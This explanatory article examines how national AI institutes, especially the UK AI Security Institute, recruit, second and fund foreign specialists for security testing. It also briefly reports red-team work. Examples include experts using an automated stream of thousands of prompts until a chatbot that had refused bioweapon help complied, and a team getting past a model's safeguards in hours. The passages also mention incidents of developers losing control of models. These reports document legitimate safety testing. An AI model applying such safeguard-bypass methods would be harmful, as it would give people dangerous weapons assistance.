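# Recruiting foreign specialists into national AI institutes for security work

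## National AI institutes and the specialists they seek

A national AI institute is a publicly funded body with a national remit to research or test artificial intelligence (AI), either inside government or at arm's length from it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first institutes for testing the most capable AI systems in November 2023, and at least half a dozen other governments have followed. Much of their work is security research into whether an AI system could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how to prevent it. AI companies employ many of the people who can do this work, some of whom are citizens of other countries. A government that wants to hire them has to decide whether it needs them, what kind of post to offer, how to appoint and vet them lawfully, and what to pay. The public record on these questions is fullest for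 the UK.

### Testing bodies and research institutes

The UK has two national institutes that work on AI security, and they are different kinds of employer. The AI Security Institute tests AI systems from inside government, and its permanent staff are civil servants. The Alan Turing Institute is a research institute with its own board of trustees.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the UK testing body with its American and Japanese counterparts. All three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers, so companies did not have to obey their findings. Their central activity was evaluation, which means giving an AI system a range of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves in relation to a particular danger. They also did research, helped to develop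 technical standards and worked with one another.

The American institute has changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks then included voluntary agreements with AI developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* (2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was still part of the Commerce Department, but the White House reportedly planned to bring in three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

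Canada, Singapore, Japan and France have comparable bodies, and Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026. The EU AI Office also evaluates models, but it has a much stronger position than the others because it regulates the whole EU market.

The Alan Turing Institute dates from 2015. Its researchers worked on environmental sustainability and health as well as defence and security. Its funding included public money, such as the £100 million that the government announced in 2024, and some philanthropic and private money. In 2025 its employees alleged that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had threatened to withdraw funding unless the institute did more defence research. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that on 15 August the institute's chief executive and chair told Kyle it would "step up" its work on defence, national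 security and sovereign capabilities. Environmental and health research would continue where it could support the government's missions and the other funders' interests.

The change of direction is documented, but the evidence for the threat is the employees' account. The institute's arm's-length status evidently gave it limited protection from the government that funded it. A foreign researcher who joined to work on health data could find the institute's priorities moving towards defence, where questions about vetting are harder to avoid.

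### The UK testing institute since 2023

A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026 traces the AI Security Institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and recalls them telling him that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Sunak announced the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, in November at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

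Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent department. It listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is a little hard to reconcile with the new criminal misuse team he announced the same day. The new name probably narrowed the institute's public purpose more than it changed what most of its researchers did.

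In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Earlier job adverts and web pages therefore list the institute under a department that no longer exists.

Published budget figures for the AI Security Institute look contradictory because they cover different periods. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030, a 2024 figure that is now out of date. The institute has since put its funding at £66 million per financial year. The Indian Express gave £360 million of government backing, presumably a total over several years, since it equals about five and a half years at £66 million. The American body receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is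 at an AI tipping point* (2026).

In October 2026 the UK government promised the institute a further £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) reported, and the Chancellor confirmed the sum in that month's Budget. Without a stated period, the amount this adds to the annual figure is unknown. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also listed separate money for biosecurity and for a new unit to investigate rogue AI agents. The bodies that receive it may well compete with the institute for the same specialists.

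Three figures for the size of the staff were in circulation in 2026: about 100 employees, more than 100 technical staff, and around 250 staff.

The largest staff figure comes from *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* (2026), an official job advert with a closing date of 6 April 2026 that uses the AI Safety Institute's old name. It covers the whole organisation, including researchers, engineers, career civil servants and professionals from other sectors. The institute's figure of more than 100 counts only technical staff, excluding its policy, operations and strategy teams. The Indian Express wrote of "roughly 100 employees" without defining the group. Growth cannot explain the gap, because that article appeared after the advert and gave the smaller number. The most likely explanation is that the newspaper reported the technical count as the total.

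A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is therefore about 250 staff, at least 100 of whom did technical work. None of the three figures separates staff by nationality, so they can't be used to estimate how many foreign specialists the institute employs.

### What the security work consists of

To test a model for cyber misuse, researchers give it a realistic attack task and measure how much of it the model can complete. One of the institute's tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Testing for chemical and biological misuse works the same way, but the evaluators need to know enough science to distinguish a workable answer from one that merely sounds right. The Indian Express described the institute's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

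A separate group, the red team, attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. It targets safeguards, the features that should make a model refuse a dangerous request. In one session that the newspaper's reporter described, four experts asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it complied. The red team shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The work requires knowing how a model responds to pressure and writing software that applies that pressure at scale.

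The institute also does longer-term research on defence. It studies alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as their makers intend) and control (how people can oversee and restrain a system that does not). In March 2025 it opened a £5 million fund for outside work on such problems, with grants of up to £200,000 for researchers worldwide, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (2025). Some of this work can therefore be done without moving to London. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024) lists both the Turing Institute and the testing institute as partners in that laboratory, which the government launched in 2024, along with the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and two universities.

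The AI Security Institute's job board has listed vacancies for a senior software engineer for chemical and biological work, an engineering lead for research on how AI influences people, and a leader for work on the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It has also carried several open calls for expressions of interest, including one for the cyber and autonomous systems team. An institute that keeps such a call open probably wants to recruit scarce specialists whenever they become available, rather than fill a particular vacancy. Software engineering is also prominent in the listings, even for the team that works on chemistry and biology.

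### What an institute needs besides people

Security capacity is the ability to find, test and reduce threats from AI or to AI. It requires people, authority, computing power and access to models, and an institute that lacks one of these may get little from the others.

Access to models has proved the least secure of the four in Britain. The institute receives models before their release under voluntary agreements with the companies, most of which are American. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the US with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from the public because of its hacking abilities. By September Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to the later Mythos 5.1. Reports followed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In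 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

It is unclear how much access the institute lost in between. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) described an American block on all testers outside the US. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026), noted that ministers never confirmed a loss on that scale. Either way, better recruitment would not have helped, because even a red team twice the size would have had no access to Mythos 5.1 that summer.

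The institute claims privileged access to the companies' "development approaches", but The Indian Express reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both statements could be true if the companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. A recruit who has recently trained such models at a company could supply some of those details from experience, as far as any remaining duty of confidentiality to that employer allows.

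The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It needs them because evaluation involves running models repeatedly, and research on defences often involves training or altering models as well as prompting them. A researcher used to a company's computing power will be much less productive without something comparable.

The British institute cannot regulate, which makes its authority harder to define. It can publish its findings, advise ministers and persuade companies to fix problems. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out the growing risks in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham used the institute's assessment before a parliamentary committee and offered companies independent evaluation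 by the institute, which is also to publish details of new international standards. The institute has real influence, but companies can still decline the evaluation.

The American centre has a fraction of the British institute's funding, and in 2024 it had only around a dozen staff. But the leading AI companies are under US jurisdiction, and the US government could apparently interrupt a foreign institute's access to them with a request. Comparing only budgets and headcounts would therefore overstate the British lead.

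### Nationality, experience abroad and company experience

In recruitment, a foreign specialist is an expert who is not a citizen of the institute's country, wherever they lived before being hired. Discussions of "international talent" often fail to distinguish citizenship from time spent working or studying abroad, or from time spent at an AI company. For a British institute, a British engineer who comes home after five years at an AI company in San Francisco has both kinds of experience but is not a foreign specialist. A Brazilian who took a doctorate in Edinburgh and then joined an AI company's London office is a foreign specialist, even if their whole career has been in Britain.

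The number of former AI-company staff at the UK's AI Security Institute is not a reliable measure of its foreign recruitment. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is an American who studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The Indian Express mentions no earlier post at an AI company. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer. She gave up that full-time post at the end of September 2026 to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her company experience is public, but the institute's short biography does not give her nationality. The same is true of its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University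 of Oxford.

Citizenship determines which nationality and visa rules apply to an appointment, while years spent abroad can complicate vetting even for a citizen. Company experience tends to raise the salary a person could earn elsewhere, and it may bring a conflict of interest. For example, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined the institute.

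If an American from a leading AI company improves a British institute's tests, the improvement may be due entirely to experience gained at the company. A British colleague from the same team would then have done as much, and the case for recruiting abroad would depend on whether such a colleague exists and would take the job.

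## Deciding whether to recruit from abroad

The decision to recruit abroad depends on whether the need is real and whether anybody already in the country could meet it soon enough. Governments have published a fair amount about their needs but much less about whom they could have hired or trained at home.

### Skills and speed

The clearest official case comes from the UK, where in 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help appointing specialists without the usual open competition. AISI argued that the team had to start quickly and needed skills that "could not be found across government", according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

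When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the institute, he found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants, according to the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The taskforce recruited some specialists from elsewhere in the UK, including Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge. The business case justified recruiting from outside the civil service, but it did not establish whether the institute also needed to recruit from abroad.

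Evidence about the national supply of specialists is thinner. City AM's *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent* reported that in February 2026 starting salaries for specialist IT and AI jobs were rising at their fastest rate in nearly 18 months, even though overall vacancies had fallen for 27 months in a row. That suggests scarcity, though few of those jobs involve testing AI for misuse. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) says that research on AI reliability and security lacks people with the right technical skills, but only as background. It asked its 53 experts only which research areas deserved priority. Cyber testing ranked fifth, based on ratings from four people. Cyber posts are therefore probably worth filling, but the survey doesn't show where an institute could find people to fill them.

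A shortage can also be temporary. In November 2026 AISI could hire people of almost any nationality for technical work but had no technical vacancies, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

Speed mattered most in 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce had to have results ready for the Bletchley Park summit in November. It measured its progress by its team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 3 to more than 50 in 11 weeks. Its second progress report, from October, gave a total of 150 by week 18. This measure is crude because it ignores the quality of the experience, but the team clearly grew fast.

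Urgency is a good reason to hire people who already have the skill, but a poor reason to prefer foreigners. They may need a visa and, if the post requires security vetting, will usually need at least two years of recent UK residence. Candidates in this field expect to go from application to first day in about a week, and someone who already lives nearby has the best chance of starting that quickly. The taskforce recruited its director, Ollie Ilott, from the prime minister's private office.

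### Company knowledge, standing and research links

Inside knowledge of AI companies is a better reason to recruit from abroad, because some of it can only be found there. In January 2025 the UK institute lacked the expertise, equipment and access to search a model's weights for dangers, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Most of the people who knew how to examine them worked at the companies that built the models.

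In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving argued that all safety research was short of staff and that technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage, particularly of senior researchers. He was encouraging readers to apply, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but he had also worked at two AI companies before joining the institute.

Britain has an unusually good alternative to recruiting from abroad because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some people with the relevant experience already live there. A Reuters report in The Indian Express described Britain as home to no major AI developer, but this is true only in the sense that Google owns DeepMind. A country without a major developer's office would have to recruit abroad or persuade a company to lend someone.

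The institute's standing with the companies is harder to credit to recruitment. TIME reported that the institute had won the industry's respect with world-class tests and had "poached" well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the companies promised Rishi Sunak early access at the Downing Street meeting in May 2023, when the taskforce was a month old and had hired almost no one.

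Recruits might have helped more when officials next asked the companies for their model weights. The companies refused, and the government then found that it could do most of its tests through a chat interface. Officials privately admitted that the request had been a mistake. A former company researcher of any nationality could probably have warned them.

Instead of relying on standing to gain access to companies, an institute could rely on domestic legal power. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* mentioned government plans to give the institute a basis in law, but two years later companies were still granting access voluntarily. A British law would also have limited reach over developers based in the US.

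Allied governments seem to value the institute for its results. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Those governments had good reason to care about the institute's speed and its access, which no other government outside the United States had. A team of British citizens with the same skills and access would presumably have impressed them as much.

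The institute also announced an office in San Francisco while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office*, it wanted to hire more people, work closely with its American counterpart and engage with the wider research community. Its press statement, quoted by CoStar News, also mentioned contact with the largest AI companies. An office abroad lets the institute employ people who would never move to London.

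Partnerships can provide many of the same links. The taskforce had 11 partner organisations by October 2023, including American groups such as RAND and Redwood Research. The institute later ran joint tests with its US counterpart and invited outside researchers to collaborate on particular problems. These arrangements work well for getting a result or an introduction, but less well when an institute needs somebody in the office every day.

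### Stated aims in Australia, Japan and Canada

Other governments have publicly put more weight on cooperation than on hiring foreigners. Australia, which has no major frontier developer of its own, signed an agreement with the UK in May 2026. The two countries' institutes will share information on the most capable models, research findings and testing methods, and may exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Jade Leung, then the British institute's chief technology officer, had already visited Australian government leaders in 2025, before Australia opened its own institute. Australia seems to want much the same things as Britain, expertise and good relations with an ally, but has chosen to seek them through cooperation.

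Japan's cabinet revised its national AI plan in July 2026. The plan calls for working more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers to expand the Japanese institute, while avoiding too much dependence on any one country or company, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. The government also wanted early access to new models and was discussing how to develop local talent, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, a second-hand account that relies partly on The Japan Times. Japan is therefore seeking access and technical help from abroad while trying to build its own workforce.

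AISI noted in its fourth progress report that Canada's agreement with the UK also included routes for secondments (temporary postings) between the two institutes.

The three countries may still hire foreigners, but there are few published arguments for doing so besides Britain's. A country with few AI companies might need foreign recruits more than Britain does, because it has fewer experienced people to hire locally. It may also struggle more to attract foreign recruits if it can't offer early access to models.

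### Objections and replies

The first worry is that the institute will come to depend on people who then leave. By November 2026 its careers page gave both Irving and Gal "former" titles, and Leung had given up her full-time post that September. Some staff described their time there to The New York Times as a "tour of duty". A small team can lose much of its ability to run a particular test when one person resigns. Foreign specialists may also leave to return to their home country, where they may have family.

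But people the institute hires at home leave too. Ilott, the official from Downing Street, gave up the directorship, and Adam Beaumont of the intelligence agency GCHQ replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The risk of losing staff comes mainly from AI companies that want the same people, and their offers are just as attractive to British citizens.

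An institute can limit the damage when staff leave by building its methods into tools. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and other governments and some developers use it, so it should remain useful after the people who wrote it leave. Experienced judgement is harder to preserve. No published figures compare how long foreign and British staff stay, so the extra risk of losing staff recruited from abroad is unknown.

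Foreign pressure is a more serious objection. A government can pressure its citizens abroad through relatives at home, laws that still apply to them, or future jobs that need its approval. Even a government friendly to the host country could do this. An American testing American models in London would be in an awkward position if the US government objected to the tests. This became more plausible in 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

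That request concerned the companies, though, and would have had the same effect on a team of only British citizens. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. Hiring only citizens would not reduce that reliance.

A foreign government could still put pressure on individual employees. The usual protections are vetting and limits on what a newcomer may see. An institute could also recruit from several countries, much as Japan wants to avoid relying on a single supplier. That would prevent any one foreign government from influencing much of the team, but it would not protect any particular employee.

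The strongest long-term objection to recruiting abroad is that it weakens the incentive to train citizens. An experienced foreign specialist produces results this year, while a trainee may need several years. If ministers judge a director on this year's results, the director will choose the foreigner and will have the same reason to do so next year. After a decade, the institute would still depend on the world market for specialists, the salaries AI companies set and the immigration rules in force. Universities would also have had less reason to teach AI security, and young citizens less reason to study it.

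Training citizens has another advantage in security work. Some of the most sensitive posts require Developed Vetting, for which applicants usually need at least ten years of UK residence. Most people who grew up in the country can meet that condition, unlike most recent arrivals. The British government has also argued for self-reliance more broadly. In October 2026 it promised a centre in Manchester to develop AI talent, as part of a package meant to reduce dependence on other countries, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

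Training citizens instead of recruiting from abroad takes time. A student who began a four-year doctorate when the taskforce opened in 2023 would finish in 2027, while the institute tested 16 models in its first year. Trainees also need teachers who have done the work. If nobody in the country has tested an unreleased model for hacking ability, hiring a foreign specialist who has may be the fastest way to train citizens, provided that the job includes teaching.

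Ministers say they will both recruit abroad and train people at home. In February 2026 Narayan promised faster visas for AI specialists together with "a domestic obsession for training British kids in AI". There seems to be no study of whether AI institutes that recruit abroad train fewer citizens as a result. The objection that foreign recruitment displaces domestic training is weak when an institute fills an urgent post for the first time, but much stronger when it recruits abroad for the same post five years later, after it has had time to train a successor.

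### Importing expertise or moving it between employers

Recruiting a foreign specialist brings new expertise into the country only if that person would otherwise have been working abroad. Hiring a foreign specialist who already works in the country moves expertise from one employer to another, although ministers and institutes often speak as though all foreign recruitment added to the national supply.

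Whether a hire is an import or a reallocation depends on where the person was working, not on their nationality. For a UK institute, a Brazilian hired from an AI company's London office would be a reallocation, and a British engineer who comes home from San Francisco would be an import.

Several of the British institute's best-known appointments look like reallocations of people already working in Britain. In early 2024, AISI's *Third progress report* announced that the institute had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, both based in Britain, along with 23 new researchers. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reports that Irving was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind when he was appointed. He quite likely moved within London, though his employer's address doesn't prove where he lived. Gal remained an associate professor at Oxford, so he divided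 his time between the university and the institute.

Xander Davies, the American who leads the red team, is the clearest example of someone who was probably recruited from abroad, since his alternative was a job in San Francisco. Leung is harder to classify because she joined from OpenAI but had written her doctoral thesis at Oxford, so she had already done part of her training in Britain.

Reallocating specialists who already work in the country can still be worth paying for. Someone who tests models for the government does work that the public can use, and the institute gains as much capacity from a local hire as from an equally good recruit from abroad. However, a local university or company loses a researcher. If that employer then recruits a replacement from abroad, the country still gains a specialist. If the researcher was about to emigrate, the institute has kept expertise that the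 country would have lost.

To measure how much expertise it had imported, an institute would need to record where each recruit lived and worked a year before joining, and preferably what other job offers they had. Counting foreign passports would not measure this.

### An invented example: six posts in a cyber testing team

This example uses an invented country, team and candidates. The country has two good computer science departments, an intelligence agency with a cyber branch and the local office of one American AI company. The country's AI institute must deliver its first test of a frontier model's hacking ability in nine months. The posts are loosely based on real vacancies in the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, which included a lead for cyber misuse tests, research engineers and software engineers.

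| Post | Decision | Reason | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | Hire abroad | No available resident has tested an unreleased model | A later deadline, or a need to see highly secret material at once |
| Network attack specialist | Hire at home | The intelligence agency has suitable people with clearance | The agency refuses to release anyone |
| Research engineer, who gets the best performance out of the model | Hire at home | A Canadian who has worked at the company's local office for six years wants the job | She accepts a better offer |
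| Software engineer | Hire at home | Many local firms employ people with the skill | The institute can't match local pay |
| Study designer, who measures how much the model helps a novice hacker | Borrow for six months | An allied institute has an expert, and the team needs the design only once | The institute decides to run such studies every year |
| Junior tester | Train | The first test can go ahead without this person | No senior colleague has time to teach |

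Filling the lead's post is the hardest decision. The test is due in nine months. A security researcher already in the country could start in two months but would need about a year to learn how to test a frontier model, so she would not be ready until month 14. The foreign candidate would need four months to arrive but could then begin at once, which leaves five months for the test. Recruiting abroad is therefore the better choice. If the deadline were 18 months, the institute should hire the local researcher and pay for her to learn.

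Once the posts are filled, the institute could truthfully call half its six-person team international, but only the lead has come from abroad to stay. The Canadian engineer already worked for another employer in the same city, and the borrowed study designer goes home after six months.

The lead's contract runs for two years and requires the lead to teach the junior tester and one other colleague. Six months before it ends, when both colleagues will have helped to run several tests, the institute should advertise the post at home. If neither they nor anyone else in the country can do the job, the institute will have a reason to look abroad again, and it should also find out why the teaching failed.

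## Choosing between hiring, secondment, advice and research grants

An institute can get expertise from abroad by hiring a specialist, borrowing one from another employer, paying one for occasional advice, commissioning a foreign organisation to do a particular piece of work, or funding researchers who stay where they are. These arrangements differ most in how much access they give to unreleased models and confidential test results. A vetted employee can work with both every day, while a professor on a grant in another country will probably never see either.

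Bringing a specialist into the institute is expensive, because the employee may need a visa, security clearance and a salary that competes with a company's. The expense is justified when the work depends on confidential material or has to start again with every new model, as safeguard testing does. By contrast, a university can develop a statistical method for estimating rare failures without anybody moving.

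Individual agreements can depart from the usual pattern below, particularly on who pays.

| Form | Who employs and pays | How long it lasts | Sensitive material within reach | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | The institute does both | No end date | Whatever the person's role and clearance allow, including unreleased models | Tools, methods and colleagues who have learned the work |
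| Fixed-term post | The institute does both | Until a date in the contract | The same as for a permanent post | The same, if the handover happens in time |
| Secondment | The home employer employs; the two employers agree who pays | A set period, then a return home | What the host allows, less anything that touches the home employer's interests | Finished work and a contact at the home employer |
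| Exchange between institutes | Each institute normally keeps employing and paying its own person | A set period | What both governments agree to share | Common methods and contacts on both sides |
| Visiting or advisory role | Another employer; the institute pays a fee, expenses or nothing | Often a renewable term | Usually selected papers and results; more for a vetted visitor on site | Advice, mostly in writing |
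| Contract with a foreign organisation | The organisation employs; the institute pays for an agreed product | Until delivery | What the contract provides for | A report or a tool |
| Grant to a researcher abroad | A university or similar host employs; the funder pays the host | Months to a few years | Usually only public models and data | Papers, code and perhaps a licence to use them |

### Permanent and fixed-term posts

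Xander Davies, an American who leads the UK institute's red team, shows what a direct hire can do. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The New York Times. An outsider would struggle to do this work because it depends on the institute's own tools and its relationship with the company, and someone must be available to repeat the attack after each attempted fix.

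The choice between a permanent and a fixed-term contract may matter less than it seems, since some of the institute's staff see even an open-ended job as a limited period of service. A fixed term suits a task with a clear end, or a specialist who always meant to go home, but time is lost at the start and end of the contract. If someone on a two-year contract takes five months to learn the institute's methods and spends the last five handing over and looking for another job, the institute gets 14 months of full work. A permanent post avoids that deadline, but the institute may keep paying for a skill it needed for only one generation of models.

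### Secondments and the problem of two employers

A secondment lets the host bring in an experienced specialist without persuading them to give up their career. UK civil service rules treat secondments separately from ordinary recruitment.

The drawback of secondment is that the secondee still depends on the home employer for promotion and a job to return to. Someone on loan from an AI company might have to test a model that close colleagues built, or might learn about a weakness in a competitor's product. A secondee from an allied government can be in an equally awkward position. For example, an American official on loan to the British institute in September 2026 would still have been employed by a government that was reportedly withholding new models from the rest of the team.

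A secondment can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, because the secondee and their colleagues become careful about what they tell each other, and the secondee never becomes a full member of the team. A written agreement can settle beforehand which tests the secondee will stay out of and what they may report to their employer. But keeping a company's secondee away from that company's models also keeps them away from the systems they know best.

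### Agreements that permit exchanges

In an exchange, each institute lends someone to the other, so neither gains staff overall. The benefit is learning how the other institute works. Several governments have agreed that their AI institutes may exchange staff, but there is much less evidence that anyone has moved.

British and Australian ministers signed a memorandum on AI safety and security in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would "open the door to staff exchanges", but the Australian accounts don't mention exchanges. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) and the ministers' release, *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, both list three aims: sharing information and expertise, joint research, and support for an international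 network of AI testing bodies.

The two governments' accounts are compatible, since an option to exchange staff need not be a main aim. But staff exchanges were evidently not what Australia most wanted to announce. Its institute was still being set up and can't have had many people to lend. The first Australians to go to London would probably have gone to learn.

Britain and the United States have been discussing exchanges for longer. When their institutes first became partners, the US Department of Commerce wrote of "exploring personnel exchanges", and UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* described an agreement to "enable expert talent transfers". A technology agreement between the two governments, dated 18 September 2025, listed "exchanging talent between the Institutes" as an aim. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the agreement was not legally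 binding, committed no money and depended on progress with a separate economic deal. The US suspended the technology agreement that December. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that British officials blamed American demands about unrelated areas of trade.

Canada's agreement with the UK also included routes for secondments, but that doesn't show that any took place. None of these agreements or announcements gives the details expected of a completed exchange, such as a named employee, a start date and a host team. People may have moved without publicity, especially for short visits. But an exchange can easily go no further than the written agreement, particularly if neither institute has set aside money for it or can spare anyone.

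### Advisers and the EU's scientific panel

Advisers keep their main jobs, so the arrangement is cheap and quick to set up but leaves them little time for the work. For example, the council that advises Canada's AI safety research programme meets once a month on Zoom, and its members receive a small annual honorarium, according to CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the programme. That is probably enough time to guide a research programme, but nowhere near enough to design a test and see it through.

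Well-known advisers have the most demands on their time. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sits on the advisory board of the UK's AI Security Institute and on the EU's scientific panel. He has also held a Canadian AI safety grant, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won a grant from the UK-led Alignment Project. His advice may be very valuable, but an institute can't plan its testing around it. A visiting researcher who spends two days a week at the institute is a better choice for work that needs regular attention, but will need vetting for sensitive work.

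The EU panel has unusually detailed public rules. It advises the EU AI Office, which enforces the law on general-purpose AI models, and it can formally alert the office to a serious risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* allows the panel up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms.

At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of the EU or of the other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which are Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That leaves at most 12 places for everyone else on a full panel of 60. The European Commission has filled 11 of these places, according to its list of members, with two people each from Canada, the UK and the US, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Commission must also try to appoint at least one national of each EU and EEA country, and no more than three. The limit on foreigners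 is based on nationality, not residence, so an Italian professor working in California would count as European.

Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also publish declarations of interest and sign a confidentiality pledge. These rules protect the panel's impartiality. They allow former company staff to serve but exclude the people with the most recent inside knowledge of how companies build models.

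Panel experts can see a company's confidential information only if the member leading a task requests it with the support of at least a third of the panel and the AI Office agrees. Even then, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task see the material. The Commission can also appoint a panel expert to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would make the adviser's role much closer to a tester's.

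The rules on pay could well discourage the most useful work. Experts receive a fee for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for risk alerts they prepare on their own initiative. A busy expert therefore has a financial reason to answer the office's questions before looking for dangers it hasn't thought of.

The Commission took about a year to appoint the panel, from opening applications in June 2025 to naming the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Once appointed, the panel could meet at short notice, and on 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

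### The UK's contract with SaferAI

On 2 October 2025 the British government awarded a contract worth £63,542.92 to SaferAI, an organisation in Paris. The official notice, Find Tender's *Justification* (2025), describes the work as a "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies", meaning an outside assessment of how the institute judges risk.

SaferAI can review the institute's methods more freely because it is not part of the institute. An outside reviewer doesn't have to worry about criticising a manager's work, as an employee may, but may still be lenient in the hope of another contract. SaferAI's work cost about a thousandth of the institute's annual funding.

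The government received one tender and held no competition. Its only explanation was an "absence of competition for technical reasons", so the public cannot tell why only SaferAI could do the review. The notice also omits how long the work would take and whether reviewers would have access to confidential results. Reviewers could assess a written method without that access, but they would need some test records to check whether staff follow it.

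An advisory contract can fail even if the contractor delivers what it promised, because the institute may not act on the report. The people who wrote it may also be working for somebody else when a question comes up six months later. The institute can reduce both problems by naming an employee who must respond to each recommendation and by paying the contractor for a few days of the reviewers' time after delivery.

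### The Alignment Project

The UK institute's largest effort to fund external research is the Alignment Project, which supports studies of alignment and control. Researchers at universities, start-ups and non-profits, or in independent teams, could apply from anywhere in the world, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. There was no restriction on nationality.

The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Most doctoral students could therefore take part but not lead. Applicants also had to pass checks on their organisation's legal registration and finances. These checks are much lighter than security vetting, but they are reasonable for researchers who will not handle secrets.

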